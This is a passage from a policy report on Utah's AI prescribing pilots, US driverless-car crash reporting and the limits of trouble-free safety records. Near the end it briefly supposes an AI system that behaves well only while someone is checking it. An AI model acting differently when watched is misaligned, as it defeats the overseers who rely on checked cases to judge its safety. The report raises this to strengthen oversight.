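The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* gives Doctronic's results about three months after launch, when it was still in the first phase. The office had received two monthly reports and had not been told of any serious safety incidents. When the AI and a physician disagreed, the company rated the possible harm from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to break the system found weaknesses, though the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office had no robust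 evidence of benefit because it had measured safety first and left most other measurements for later phases.

These results are little evidence of how safe the AI would be alone. A physician approved every renewal, and should have caught any dangerous recommendation. The disagreements are more informative than the absence of incidents, but they can also miss errors, because a physician who would reject a bad conclusion may not notice that the AI failed to ask the patient a question it should have asked.

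Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that on 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), it pointed out that physicians were still approving every renewal and suggested that the board had broken the spirit of the state's open meetings law by acting outside a public meeting.

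The state answered the immediate worry well, since suspending a service in which physicians check everything would prevent little harm. But the board had good reason to object early, because its role is only advisory and objections to a second phase are best raised before that phase begins. The board later set up a working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on new proposals.

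The office has since tightened the agreement. Originally, Doctronic could leave the first phase after 250 cases in total. Its approved list had 192 entries, including blood thinners, antidepressants and asthma inhalers, so the average drug would have come up only once or twice. Now each group of medicines needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance. If the groups match the nine classes on the approved list, the total is 2,250. The office also removed butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets that can cause dependence, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones. These changes to Doctronic's contract applied what the office learned from the pilot, but they did not change the law.

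Doctronic's first 12-month term began when the parties signed, so it ended in October 2026, about nine months after patients began using the service. Any continuation needed a new decision from the office.

### The later pilots

Utah's second renewal pilot is narrower and has clearer pass marks. Legion Health's AI renews prescriptions for maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety. A physician approves the first 250 requests in advance and must agree with the AI on more than 98% of them, which allows at most four disagreements. Physicians review the next 1,000 afterwards and must agree on more than 99%, which allows at most nine. These figures come from the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's original proposal listed agreement rates as a measure but set no minimum.

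In October 2026 the state added three more pilots. August AI renews prescriptions, Expect Fitness provides care plans for pelvic floor therapy, and Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. All three could eventually lead to care without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). Utah also signed agreements with two large hospital systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, to test tools and report back (KPCW, 2026, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*).

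Nolla's pilot goes further than the renewals because its AI decides on a patient's first prescription, when no physician has already examined the patient and chosen the drug. Oversight loosens in three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions after they are made. After that, they check a weekly sample.

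The office describes the stages for pilots of this type a little differently. At first, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. A company can apply to move on only after the physicians have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and the AI has missed no "hard stops", conditions that require it to refuse or hand over the case. The last stage is a monthly check of at least 10% of prescriptions.

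| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Renews common medicines | Renews psychiatric medicines | Issues first acne prescriptions |
| Physician approves in advance | 250 prescriptions in each drug group (at first, 250 patients in all) | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
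| Later checks | 5 to 10% each month | Random monthly sample | Weekly sample |
| Agreement required | No figure in the original proposal | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

New prescriptions need less agreement than renewals, probably because two dermatologists may reasonably choose different creams for the same face, and the wrong cream seldom does lasting damage. Nolla's AI can prescribe only mild treatments applied to the skin. It may not prescribe isotretinoin, an acne pill that causes severe birth defects, and it must turn away or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant, breastfeeding or severely affected. The office says it is more reluctant to test a use when a mistake could do more serious or less reversible damage.

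Unlike M-Pesa's letter, these newer pilots also have automatic safeguards. If a serious injury, data breach or critical failure occurs, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and a physician must again approve everything the AI does. A company that misses a benchmark cannot advance.

Even so, the stages limit how many patients the AI treats without close checking, but not how many it treats in total. Doctronic's proposal sets no ceiling on patients in the last stage, although in some economic models a hard cap is the best policy while a regulator is still learning. And 100 cases without a failure can rule out only fairly common failures.

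### From pilots to law

Utah has not yet shown that any pilot led to a law. The closest candidate is the office's first agreement, signed in December 2024 with ElizaChat, which was developing a mental health chatbot app that schools could offer to teenagers. In 2025 the legislature passed H.B. 452, which limits what mental health chatbots may do with personal information and requires them to disclose that they are AI.

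The office lists H.B. 452 among the laws it supported but does not credit the ElizaChat pilot. A strong link is unlikely because the legislature passed the bill only about three months after the agreement. Lawmakers may have learned from the negotiations with the company, or from the office's wider research into the subject, but they could not have had a year of results. The office has also backed laws on AI disclosure, deepfakes and moving data between social media platforms, and it does not trace any of them to a pilot.

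So far, Utah's pilots have improved later pilots more clearly than the law. But the state's AI office is two years old and its prescribing pilots began only in 2026, so it deserves some patience. Each year before 30 November, it reports its findings and any recommended legislation to the legislature. *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) describes the state's method as learning as it goes.

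### Volunteers and the market that follows

If Doctronic and Legion finish their pilots with excellent records and Utah then allows any company to renew prescriptions by AI, the new companies may do worse, for several reasons.

The first companies chose to apply and were willing to publish their terms, accept monthly reporting and let outsiders attack their systems. A company with a careless product would have been less likely to volunteer, and the office would probably have rejected its application. Once the rules change, that company can enter the market too.

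The companies that volunteer also know that the state is watching. One bad news story could end a pilot that a company hopes to repeat in other states, so it has good reason to hire enough physicians and refer doubtful cases. Later companies competing on price would have reason to hire fewer physicians and refer fewer cases. Nolla's prices already start at $4.99 a month, which does not pay for much of a physician's time.

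Patients and reviewers may change as well. The early patients can manage identity checks and photographs on a phone, and some people excluded from a pilot may use the service once it reaches the wider market. Physicians probably pay close attention to the first hundred cases they check, but after thousands of sound recommendations they may start approving by habit. A high agreement rate would then be weak evidence that the recommendations are sound.

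A failure in a sandbox is stronger evidence than a success. If careful companies that volunteered for close supervision still harm patients, an open market would very likely harm more. A pilot without harm shows only that the product can be safe under the pilot's conditions, including physician involvement, exclusions and monthly reports.

The safest way to act on a good result would be to write those conditions into the permanent rule, then drop them one at a time and monitor after each change. Utah could also admit some less polished applicants, with tighter caps on patients, to see how an ordinary company performs. But both measures would put off innovative firms, which a sandbox exists partly to attract. Companies that did well in the pilots would have mixed views of strict permanent rules, which would cost them money but also keep out cheaper rivals.

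## Making companies report failures: driverless cars in the United States

Utah decides in advance how many patients a company's AI may treat under close supervision, but the United States has mostly let makers of driverless cars expand at their own pace and relied on crash reports to find problems.

No federal rule sets out how a driverless car must drive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, writes standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and air bags. A manufacturer certifies that its own vehicle meets them and may sell it without waiting for approval. If NHTSA later finds a dangerous defect, it can order a recall. The states regulate driving skill by testing and licensing human drivers.

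Permission for driverless taxis therefore comes from the states. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial service, and the state's Public Utilities Commission must also approve paid rides. Texas for years required no special permit and barred its cities from adding their own rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) reports that companies and researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether these cars are safe. California's permits are a form of provisional permission because the state can withdraw them, whereas NHTSA never gave any permission that it could withdraw.

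### The Standing General Order

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered 108 companies to report crashes, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The agency used an existing power to demand information from manufacturers, so it did not have to write a regulation first. Until then, manufacturers' quarterly reports did not show which vehicles were automated, and manufacturers had to report a death only if somebody claimed that a defect was involved.

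The Standing General Order covers two kinds of technology. Driver assistance can steer and control speed, but a person has to watch the road the whole time. An automated driving system, the kind driverless taxis use, does all the driving in at least some conditions.

A company must report a crash if its system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Without that window, a company could leave out crashes in which the system switched off, or a person took over, just before the collision. The company must report once it hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not confirmed the facts. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company that fails to report fully and truthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

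That 2025 amendment, which took effect on 16 June, relaxed several of the requirements.

| | Before the 2025 amendment | Since the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days, update if there is new information |
| Air bag goes off | Five days | Five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Five days, both technologies | Five days, automated driving systems only |
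| Other crashes, automated driving systems only | All of them, monthly | Monthly, if damage exceeds $1,000, the car hit something, or no other vehicle was involved |
| A month with no crashes | Company must file a report confirming this | No report |
| Several companies linked to one crash | Each reports | One reports, unless another has different information |

NHTSA gives its reasons for extending the one-day deadline in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. The deadline forced companies to keep staff on call through weekends and holidays, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. Companies also tended to contact officials directly about the worst crashes. The longer deadline probably does little harm. Dropping the monthly report for months without crashes is harder to defend, because a company that no longer has to sign a statement that it had no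 crashes may not check.

The order now names 106 companies. NHTSA expects about 9,600 filings a year, including first reports of roughly 5,400 crashes involving automated driving systems and 3,700 involving driver assistance. It estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on these filings, at a staff cost of about $2.4 million, which is very little for an industry in which individual companies have spent billions.

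### Cruise leaves out the dragging

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission allowed it to charge for rides across the city at any hour. On 2 October a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her before stopping. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

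Cruise reported the collision to NHTSA the next day, within the deadline, but left out the dragging in both that report and the ten-day update. Cruise employees also played footage of the crash for regulators on video calls. They knew about the dragging but did not mention it because they expected the video to show it. The Department of Motor Vehicles said it saw footage only up to the first stop, while Cruise insisted that it had played the whole recording. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it. The firm also found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging.

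The department learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits because it considered the cars unsafe and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later, and in November it recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they behaved after a crash.

The penalties came much later. Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission in June 2024 and $1.5 million to NHTSA that September. In November it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors, which had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

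Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company of its size. Losing its permits, which only California could revoke, did far more damage. But the federal order required Cruise to describe the crash, which made its omission an offence. Without that duty, the omission would have been much harder to prosecute.

Cruise met the one-day deadline, so faster reporting would not have helped. NHTSA needed someone to check the report against the footage. NHTSA's settlement also made Cruise report how many vehicles it was running and how far they drove, which the Standing General Order does not require of anyone.

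### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. In September 2025 one of its cars in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. The car hit nobody, so Waymo had no crash to report. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month because video of the incident had appeared in the news.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had better evidence. Its buses carry cameras to catch drivers who pass them illegally, and by late November the cameras had recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the school year began. Waymo said it had updated its whole fleet by 17 November, and in December it filed a recall covering about 3,000 cars. In a recall like this, the company sends the cars new software and they stay on the road.

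The district's cameras kept recording violations after the update. The district asked Waymo to stop operating at the times when children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo declined, citing its lower injury rate compared with human drivers. Neither the district nor the city could force it to stop.

The district's police said that nearly all human drivers who get one ticket for passing a school bus never get another. Waymo looks worse than an ordinary offender by that measure, but its fleet is out all day and meets far more school buses than one person does. A fair comparison would use violations per bus encountered, and nobody published that figure.

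In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, began its own inquiry. It found that in one case the car had asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car passed the bus. Teaching the cars to recognise buses better would not have prevented this mistake. Both agencies were still investigating in July, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

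In Collingridge's terms, the technology was easy to control, because Waymo could change thousands of cars without bringing any into a garage. But NHTSA had no standard test for stopping at a school bus, so it could not check the repair itself before the cars were driving near children again. The repair was instead checked with the district's cameras.

### What the reports leave out

NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive, although driverless taxis log every mile. Without those figures, nobody can fairly compare the companies' safety from the crash reports alone. By contrast, Kenya's central bank received the volume of M-Pesa transactions every month, and Doctronic has to tell Utah how many prescriptions its AI approved and refused.

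Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, which outside researchers have used to calculate crash rates. A company with a poor record has less reason to publish its mileage. Without mileage, crash rates cannot be compared, but mileage alone would not settle whether the cars are safe, because rare harms take a great deal of driving to measure.

Some companies also know much more than others about their own crashes. Driverless taxis carry many sensors and report to their operators, so NHTSA usually hears about their crashes quickly and in detail. Cars with driver assistance mostly belong to private owners, and some send the manufacturer little or no data. If the owner never reports the crash, or doesn't mention that the system was on, the manufacturer may never learn that the system was involved. NHTSA warns on its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page that a manufacturer with good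 data may therefore report more crashes than one without. This gives manufacturers a small reason to learn less about their crashes, since they don't have to report the ones they never hear about. Some companies have also filed driver-assistance crashes as crashes of automated driving systems, and vice versa.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. NHTSA still sees all of this and can investigate, but outsiders cannot use it to check the agency's work. Tesla, for example, withheld the written accounts of early crashes in its Austin taxi service, which left the public with little more than a list of dates and types of damage. Companies have a fair claim to protect trade secrets, but the account of a simple crash, such as a car hitting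 a fence, rarely contains any.

The most serious gap concerns failures that don't involve a crash. On 8 July 2026 NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. In late May, according to local news reports, a Waymo car in Dallas had partly blocked the route of fire engines heading to a burning apartment building. Morrison called these failures a "functional insufficiency" and summoned developers to meetings.

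A driverless car can cause a death by blocking an ambulance, even if the car isn't damaged. San Francisco's fire department logged more than 50 cases of interference in 2023, about three years before the federal warning. City officials told California's regulators, who expanded Cruise's and Waymo's service anyway. In a 2026 letter, *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities*, NACTO, an association of city transport officials, urges NHTSA to take account of cities and emergency crews in its national plans.

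Several commenters asked NHTSA this year to widen the reporting. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency kept the order unchanged, declining to add near misses because of the extra work for companies. It argues that the order gives early warning of defects, that the agency also reviews complaints and news reports, and that it would rather concentrate on severe crashes than minor ones.

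That answer makes sense for near misses in general, because nobody agrees on what counts as one and a cautious company might file thousands of reports. It is less convincing for school buses and ambulances, because passing a stopped school bus is a specific offence and a fire crew knows when a car is in its way. NHTSA could easily add those two events to the form.

### The rules under way in 2026

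NHTSA is working on two kinds of rule. One adapts equipment standards that assume a human driver. In June 2026 the agency proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive, though the headline of Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026) makes the change sound final. These vehicles would still have to stop within the same distance as any other car. Similar work covers wipers, lights and gear controls. In October the agency proposed further equipment rules, including cyan lights to mark driverless cars. Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, argued that the package suits Tesla, but Amazon's Zoox would also benefit because it too builds a taxi without a steering wheel.

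Until those rules are final, a company can ask for an exemption. Zoox received one for commercial service in a package that NHTSA announced on 30 July 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026). It was the first exemption for commercial taxis without a steering wheel or pedals (Fischer, 2026, *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*). Federal law limits such an exemption to 2,500 vehicles a year, which is the closest the federal system comes to a cap on exposure.

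Tesla did not use that route. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It certified that they met every standard that applied to them. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The agency wants to know how far the certification depended on Tesla deciding that some standards did not apply to the Cybercab.

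Tesla's argument may be right, because a rule about where a driver's mirror sits makes little sense in a car without a driver. But a company that certifies its own car is not subject to the cap of 2,500, and Tesla told the agency that it plans to expand gradually to more vehicles and places. The audit will examine Tesla's decision while the cars are already carrying passengers. If NHTSA disagrees with Tesla in a year, it may have to recall a much larger fleet.

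The other kind of rule would address driving itself. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports an interview in which Morrison said NHTSA would define "behavioral competencies", the things a driverless car must be able to do, and a test for each. He wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes. The agency aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

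The rulemaking has barely begun. The Office of Management and Budget lists it in the federal regulatory agenda as rule 2127-AM99, at the "prerule" stage, with a first notice due in October 2026. The notice had apparently not appeared by early December. In it, regulators would only ask the public how to assess these cars. A proposed rule, another round of comments and a final rule would have to follow.

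Federal standards have to be objective, so that two laboratories testing the same car get the same result. Objective tests work well for failures people already know about, but badly for unknown ones. A test track can include a school bus with its lights flashing, a row of cones, or a fire engine parked across two lanes. But before October 2023, few people would have thought to write a test for a car with a pedestrian trapped underneath it. A company can also tune its software to pass a fixed set of scenes.

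The agenda lists the driving rule as deregulatory, partly because companies now face differing state laws. The transport department says states will keep control of licensing and traffic enforcement. But a federal standard normally overrides a state standard on the same subject, and a federal test of driving ability looks a lot like a licensing test. If companies that passed it used the result to challenge state permits, California could lose the power it used against Cruise.

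### What five years of reports have contributed

The reports have been useful for enforcement. NHTSA says the driver-assistance reports have informed numerous investigations. The agency could not have followed up on thousands of crashes without knowing about them. The order also exposed companies to penalties for lying, and Cruise was fined for submitting a false report.

The crash reports have contributed much less to the rules so far. The equipment changes did not need crash data. Engineers and lawyers searched the existing standards for places that assume a driver, which they could have done with no driverless cars on the road. In a March report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) described methods for testing driving performance as still under research, including simulations and tests that mix virtual objects with real ones.

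Crash reports ought to matter most for the driving rule, but most of the incidents behind this year's push came to light in other ways. A video and a school district's cameras exposed the school bus violations, and emergency crews had complained about blocked fire engines for years. Waymo also recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway service in 2026 after some drove through construction zones at speed. None of these faults has to cause a crash, so crash reports alone would have given NHTSA a poor list of skills to test.

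A defender of the order could answer that NHTSA designed it to find defects, not to write standards, and that the draft rule is not public. The crash reports may supply many of the rule's scenarios. They could show, for instance, whether driverless cars tend to be hit from behind because they brake unexpectedly. That would help, but NHTSA will struggle to set a pass mark from the reports. To decide how often a car may fail, the agency needs to know how often it succeeds, and it never required companies to report that.

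NHTSA seems to have learned from the reports how to run a reporting system. After four years it knew which crashes led to investigations, and it stopped requiring reports of the rest. That makes sense for finding defects, but it also removes many of the minor crash reports that a rule-writer would want, because minor crashes are common enough to allow comparisons between companies.

NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. That would be a natural time to add mileage, school buses and emergency scenes to the reporting requirements. Otherwise the current order lapses in April 2028, about nine months before the agency's target date for finishing its first rules on driving.

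## How much trouble-free use shows that a technology is safe

Utah lets a company's AI work with less checking once it has handled a few hundred cases well. Regulators of driverless cars make a similar decision whenever a company wants to expand. Both need to know how much a clean record proves about safety, and statisticians have a short formula for this.

### The rule of three

Suppose every use of a product has the same chance, p, of causing a failure, and that one use has no effect on the next. The chance that a single use goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n uses all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a long clean run is unlikely. By the usual 95% standard, the highest p that still fits a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

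(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. After n uses without a failure, a regulator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this rule of three in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) used it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to caution fellow surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations without any disasters. In the published series of appendix and gall bladder removals they examined, no patient had lost a limb or died from a major blood vessel injury. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

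The bound may be far higher than the real risk. A surgeon with 25 clean operations has a bound of 12% because the series is short. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should also use what they already know, since treating the upper bound as the risk can lead to bad decisions. Doctors know, for example, that mild acne creams rarely do serious harm, so 100 clean prescriptions should leave them less worried than the formula alone would. Less is known about a new AI system, and the people who know most about it usually work for its developer.

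### Utah's thresholds

Nolla's AI, which prescribes those creams, moves to lighter checking after 100 patients and again after 500. If there are no failures in the first 100 cases, the true failure rate could still be about 3%. After 500 cases without a failure, it could still be about 0.6%.

A harm that occurs once in 10,000 uses has only about a 5% chance of appearing in 500 cases. Reaching a 95% chance would require the AI to treat about 30,000 patients, and by then physicians would be checking only a weekly sample. Utah's stages can catch common mistakes, but for rare ones the state relies mostly on having chosen drugs that seldom cause serious harm.

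Doctronic now needs 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines. If all 250 are free of errors, the upper bound on the error rate for that group is 1.2%. Pooling the groups would give a much lower bound, but it would apply to each group only if the AI is about equally reliable with all of them. The AI could handle inhalers well and still make mistakes with blood thinners.

An AI can also pass by luck. To pass, Legion's AI must disagree with physicians on no more than four of its first 250 requests. If its true disagreement rate were 3%, well above the 2% the state has in mind, it would still pass about one time in eight.

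### How many miles it takes

In 2013 Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died in crashes, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is no higher. Dividing 3 by the human rate gives about 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

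Even cars twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail that test, with only about a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. Cars exactly as safe would have a 5% chance. Once somebody dies, the regulator has to estimate the fleet's death rate and compare it with the human one, which takes much longer.

| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
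|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if there are no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers of self-driving cars could not prove them safe by test-driving them before release, at least in terms of deaths and injuries. They recommended simulations, pilot studies and rules that regulators plan from the start to revise.

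The estimate of billions of miles assumes a modest improvement in safety. If driverless cars caused 80% fewer deaths, several hundred million miles would probably be enough, because a larger difference takes fewer miles to detect.

### What Waymo's record shows

Google's driverless car project, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's simplest test.

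Those miles included a death, however. In September 2025 a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as it was pulling into a parking lot. The rider landed in front of another car and later died in hospital, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). The Waymo may not have been at fault, but the human rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one. With one death, the distance needed to show a rate no worse than the human one rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths.

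Injury crashes are common enough to compare with those of human drivers. Waymo reports about 3 crashes with a serious injury or worse, and estimates that human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same cities. It reports about 180 crashes with any injury, compared with an estimated 1,020 or so for human drivers. Waymo calculates these figures itself, but it uses crash reports that it must file with NHTSA, and it publishes the data so that others can check them.

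*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper, applied the method to data from 56.7 million miles. It sorted crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes. This breakdown is more informative than a single total because it suggests where the cars' advantage lies. However, Waymo's own researchers conducted the study.

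The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in a paper it has submitted to a journal. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read hundreds of crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. None was fatal, but human drivers on the same kinds of road would have been in only about one fatal crash over that distance, so cars no safer than people would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes.

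Researchers led by the insurer Swiss Re found no bodily injury claims against Waymo in its first 3.8 million driverless miles. A later study covering 25.3 million miles did find such claims, at a rate 92% lower than for human drivers. By the rule of three, the true rate could have been as high as 0.8 claims per million miles even after 3.8 million miles without one, so the first result did not rule out later claims.

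Together, these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash and injure people less often than human drivers on the city streets where they have operated. The size of the advantage is less certain. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, while IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 35% fewer crashes of the kind people report to police. Injury crashes are a narrower category. The benchmarks also differ, because IIHS compared the cars with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most.

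Almost half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Teoh and colleagues also point out that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not make a car safe. Their results don't cover other American companies, because only Waymo publishes its mileage.

### Four ways the arithmetic breaks

The rule of three assumes that each use tests the same product under the same conditions, that failures are independent, and that somebody notices every failure. With new technology, all of these assumptions can be wrong.

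Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that every software update potentially invalidates earlier experience. Waymo drove roughly 16 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. If it updated its software monthly and the mileage count restarted each time, a month without a death would rule out only death rates above about 17 times the human rate.

Restarting the count after every update is too strict, since most updates leave most of the software unchanged. Waymo pools all its versions, arguing that smaller samples would show less and that researchers also pool automatic braking systems from several manufacturers. It also tests each version before release. The pooled record is good evidence that Waymo's way of developing and testing cars works, but weaker evidence about the version on the road today. The same would apply in Utah if a company replaced the AI model behind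 its service after the 500th patient.

A technology's users and uses also change. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A company that moved its self-driving cars from Phoenix to San Francisco could see its crash rate rise sharply even if the software were just as good, and one that expanded mainly into easier places could appear to improve. Results from a medical pilot can shift in the same way when it expands to different patients.

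Copies of a program also tend to fail together, because they share the same flaws. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of stalling on any given day, the fleet will probably have about ten stalls in 100 days. If instead there is a 1-in-10,000 chance each day that a software fault stalls every car at once, the average car stalls just as often, but the fleet has a 99% chance of going 100 days without a stall.

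A regulator who counted 100,000 failure-free car-days for that second fleet would conclude that the failure rate was at most 3 in 100,000, less than a third of the true rate. For a fault that all the cars share, the regulator has only 100 days of evidence and can conclude only that the failure rate is at most 3% a day.

In April 2026, driverless taxis run by Apollo Go stopped at about the same time across the Chinese city of Wuhan, some of them on freeways. Several crashes seem to have followed. Apollo Go had announced more than 118 million driverless miles by February. Human drivers make mistakes separately, so a city can usually cope with them, but an average crash rate does not show how many failures might happen at once.

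Finally, the people watching may miss failures, and a regulator seldom knows what share they miss. If they notice only one failure in ten, a product that fails at rate p appears to fail at rate p/10, and the sample needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure grows from 3/p to 30/p. For a harm that strikes once in 10,000 uses, that is 300,000 uses instead of 30,000. At that detection rate, after 500 cases with no reported harm, the failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, rather than 0.6%.

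Human drivers' crashes are missed too. IIHS estimates that people fail to report around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes, whereas Waymo's sensors record even light contact. Without a correction, human drivers would look safer than they are, so missed crashes probably make driverless cars look worse by comparison.

### Circumstances the product has not met

The overall failure rate depends on how often a difficult circumstance arises and how often the product fails when it does. A clean record puts an upper limit only on these two rates multiplied together. If the circumstance has never arisen, even a long record contains no evidence about what the product would do in it.

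Through 2025, for example, none of the cities in Waymo's safety comparison had appreciable snow. A car that lost control every time it drove on snow could have covered all of those 170.7 million miles without revealing the problem, then crashed repeatedly in its first northern winter. Waymo has surely thought about snow, and a regulator can require tests for it, but the greater danger comes from conditions that nobody has thought to test.

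In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco. Unable to continue, it stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. About two minutes later an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Millions of trouble-free miles on city streets had given little evidence of how the car would behave on a freeway.

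A month later a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo, and the car ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. After the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in 2023, staying still after a collision must have looked like the safe choice. It usually is, but here it was wrong because the wheel was on the teenager's foot. An AI system that behaved well only while someone was checking it would be even harder to catch by counting trouble-free uses, because every use that was checked would be trouble-free.

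Developers can create some rare circumstances on purpose. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in the drivers' place. The software avoided every crash in the role of the driver who had started the crash, and 82% in the role of the other driver. This gives useful evidence about fatal crashes without further deaths, but it covers only kinds of crash that people have already had, and it depends on how realistic the simulation is.

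A regulator can ask how often a product has faced each difficult situation, as well as how often people have used it. If a fleet had responded correctly to all 300 stopped school buses it encountered, the rule of three would put its failure rate at no more than about 1% per bus. Knowing only that the fleet had driven 300 million miles would not give the regulator that figure.

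## How fast to widen use while still learning: three economic models

The rule of three shows how little a short clean record proves, but a regulator still has to decide how many people may use a technology while the record grows. Wider use brings benefits sooner and may reveal harms sooner, but it also puts more people at risk if the technology turns out to be dangerous.

Since 2023 economists have built several models of how fast to widen use of a new technology. The models reach different answers mainly because they make different assumptions about how people find out that a technology is dangerous. The danger may emerge over time, however few people use the technology, or it may emerge only through use. The firm may also find out before the regulator and have reasons to carry on. The numbers in these models are illustrations, not forecasts.

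### If danger comes to light with time

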